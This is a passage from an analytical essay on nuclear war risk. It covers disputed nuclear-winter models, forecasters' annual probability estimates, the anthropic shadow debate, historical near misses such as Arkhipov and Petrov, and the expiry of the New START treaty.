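Researchers disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from a careers-advice charity, covers nine published papers that estimate the cooling after a nuclear war. Six have the climate scientist Alan Robock or Brian Toon as an author. For a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 small weapons, Robock and Toon's models show a drop of 1 to 2°C that lasts 3 to 10 years. A team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, modelled the same war and found a drop of at most 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. The famine estimates rest on simulations like Robock and Toon's, so they would be much too high if Reisner's team is right.

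Both sides have had funding from organisations with an interest in the result. The American defence and energy departments paid for the Los Alamos study, while Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons paid for another that broadly agrees with Robock and Toon. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the split to the 1980s. University scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. Ross is more critical of the laboratories, which he says don't collaborate with the university researchers.

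The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review commissioned by the US Congress, did not settle the dispute. It identifies two especially uncertain stages: the fires and their emissions at the start, and the responses of ecosystems and people at the end. Errors also accumulate from one stage to the next. According to Ross, existing studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if enough soot rose high enough. A United Nations panel plans to publish its own study in 2027.

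### How likely is a nuclear war?

80,000 Hours collected every estimate it could find since 2000 and converted them to annual probabilities.

| Source | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting website (2024) | Nuclear exchange | 0.28% |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Survey (2008) | Nuclear war with at least 1 million deaths | 0.39% |
| Good Judgment, a forecasting company (2018) | Detonation by a state that kills at least one person | 0.40% |
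| Forecasters with strong records (2022) | Nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.54% |
| Nuclear experts in the same tournament (2022) | Nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.61% |
| Metaculus (2024) | Detonation as an act of war | 0.92% |
| Applied Physics Laboratory (2021) | Nuclear war | 1.00% |
| Lugar survey of experts (2005) | Nuclear attack | 2.21% |

These sources disagree more than the percentages suggest. A war with a million deaths must be much rarer than a detonation that kills at least one person, yet the second and third rows give them almost the same probability.

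Most estimates of the risk are informed guesses. In the Lugar survey, which an American senator's office conducted, 79 experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Only 18 of them gave the most common answer, 1 to 9 per cent. Scouras points out that most of the experts must therefore have been wrong. He also notes that individual estimates tend to cluster at 1 or 50 per cent, which suggests that intuition about this risk is coarse. The engineer Martin Hellman used a more formal analysis and estimated a 0.1 to 0.2 per cent chance per year that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear use.

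These probabilities include much smaller nuclear wars, so they are not directly comparable with the break-even for 5 billion deaths. Suppose the annual chance of any nuclear war is 0.5 per cent, and that 80 per cent of these wars kill 100,000 people, 15 per cent kill 100 million and 5 per cent kill 5 billion. The average toll is then 265 million, which gives 1.3 million expected deaths a year, or 16 per 100,000 people. That is well below the 7.4 to 9.0 million deaths prevented on the generous assumption, but above the 0.8 million on the stricter one.

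The largest wars account for 94 per cent of the expected deaths in this example because the distribution is heavy-tailed. If they made up 1 per cent of nuclear wars instead of 5, the expected toll would fall by about three-quarters, but nobody has the data to estimate that share.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The record since 1945 is moderate evidence against a very high risk of nuclear war. If the annual probability had been 3 per cent, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would have been 9 per cent. At 1 per cent it would have been 45 per cent, and at 0.15 per cent it would have been 89 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a risk near the break-even probability for a war that kills 300 million people, but it can't rule out a risk several times the break-even probability for a war that kills 5 billion.

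Some researchers think survival deserves even less weight as evidence. If a nuclear war had wiped out humanity in 1962, nobody would be plotting death rates today. Anyone who can plot them lives in a world that survived, however poor its chances were.

Using asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars as examples, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made the general argument in *Anthropic shadow* that historical records systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that can destroy all observers. In a hypothetical example, each of 1,000 dangerous planets has a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and each of 1,000 safer planets has a 10 per cent chance. Half of all catastrophes kill everyone on the planet.

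| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 900 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 250 | 50 |
| Catastrophe without survivors | 250 | 50 |

Catastrophes strike half of the dangerous planets, but only a third of those that still have inhabitants (250 of 750) have had one. The inhabitants would therefore underestimate the risk if they judged it by how often catastrophes had struck inhabited dangerous planets.

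The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out part of the evidence, because survival is more likely on a safe planet. People who know of no catastrophe in their past, and don't know which kind of planet they live on, should compare 900 safer planets with 500 dangerous ones, which gives odds of 1.8 to 1 that theirs is safer. The bias in the record and the evidence from survival cancel out, so ordinary reasoning gives the same odds, based on a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe on a safer planet and a 50 per cent chance on a dangerous one.

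*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, illustrates the objection with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player who survives the first round should keep the same gun for the second, because it is almost certainly the safer one. Survival is evidence about the gun even though the player could not have observed their own death.

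The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies the same reasoning to the Cold War. Suppose that beforehand the Cold War was equally likely to have carried a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The chance of survival was then 1 per cent or 90 per cent, so having survived makes the lower risk 90 times as likely as the higher one. With less extreme assumptions, survival is much weaker evidence. If annual risks of 0.15 per cent and 1 per cent seemed equally likely at the start, eighty years without a nuclear war make the lower risk only twice as likely as the higher one.

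The objections to the anthropic shadow are convincing, and it applies only weakly to nuclear war in any case. Even a war that killed 5 billion people would leave more than 3 billion alive, and some of them could record what had happened. The record's main weakness is that it covers only eighty years. It is also subject to a simpler kind of selection, because people can cite the low curve as proof of successful deterrence only as long as deterrence has not failed.

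### Near misses

Near misses provide evidence about the risk that a count of deaths leaves out. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. 80,000 Hours describes several well-known ones:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, refused to authorise it.
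- In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and did not report them.
- In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket for an American missile. Russia had received notice of the launch, but the message had not reached them. President Boris Yeltsin decided not to retaliate.

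How close each incident came to war matters more than the number of incidents. Sixty incidents in the 73 years to 2018 is about 0.8 a year. If each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, the annual risk was 0.8 per cent, and the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all sixty was 55 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, the annual risk was 0.08 per cent, and the chance of avoiding war was 94 per cent. The break-even annual risk for 5 billion deaths on the generous assumption lies between those two annual risks.

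Even people at the centre of the Cuban crisis disagreed about how dangerous it had been. President Kennedy said he had put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put the risk at no more than 1 in 100. Neither knew how close the submarine had come to firing. One can read that episode as luck, because Arkhipov might have been elsewhere, or as evidence that officers hesitate before starting a nuclear war.

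False alarms are a problem for the claim that nuclear weapons keep the peace. Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons* explains that several countries are prepared to launch their weapons on warning of an attack, which gives leaders only minutes to decide. Fear of retaliation may stop a leader from starting a war, but it is less likely to stop one who wrongly believes the enemy has already launched its missiles.

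### Are the extreme death tolls exaggerated?

Scouras criticises the use of the death-rate graph to defend nuclear weapons, but he also thinks that some opponents of the weapons exaggerate. He rejects the idea that nuclear war could cause human extinction, whether through an ignited atmosphere, worldwide fallout, the loss of the ozone layer or, the most recent fear, nuclear winter. He suspects that some campaigners talk about extinction because it seems a more persuasive argument for disarmament. Our World in Data, however, calls it unclear whether humanity could survive a full-scale nuclear war.

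80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20 to 50 per cent, but the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, at about 0.01 per cent. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the National Academies want researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and focus less on extreme cases.

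If the sceptics are right about famine, the case for nuclear weapons becomes much stronger. For a war that kills 50 million people, the break-even probability is 15 to 18 per cent a year on the generous assumption, far above every published estimate. On the stricter assumption it is 1.6 per cent, still above every estimate except the Lugar survey's. But those results apply only if attacks on cities also remain limited. With 300 million direct deaths and no famine, the break-even probability on the stricter assumption is 0.3 per cent, below almost every estimate.

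### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. Gebara (2026), an American general responsible for Air Force nuclear policy, told Congress in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that the two countries had no formal limits on their nuclear weapons for the first time in over 50 years. Gebara added that China had more than 600 deliverable warheads and was on course for over 1,000 by 2030.

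With larger arsenals, a nuclear war could kill more people, but their effect on the probability of war is less clear. Scouras warns that cutting arsenals might make war more likely by making it less terrible, and by the same logic larger ones could make it less likely. 80,000 Hours points out that international tension tends to produce both bigger arsenals and a higher risk of war. All the probability estimates in the table date from before the treaty expired. The two countries last had no formal limits before 1972, in the period that included the Cuban missile crisis.
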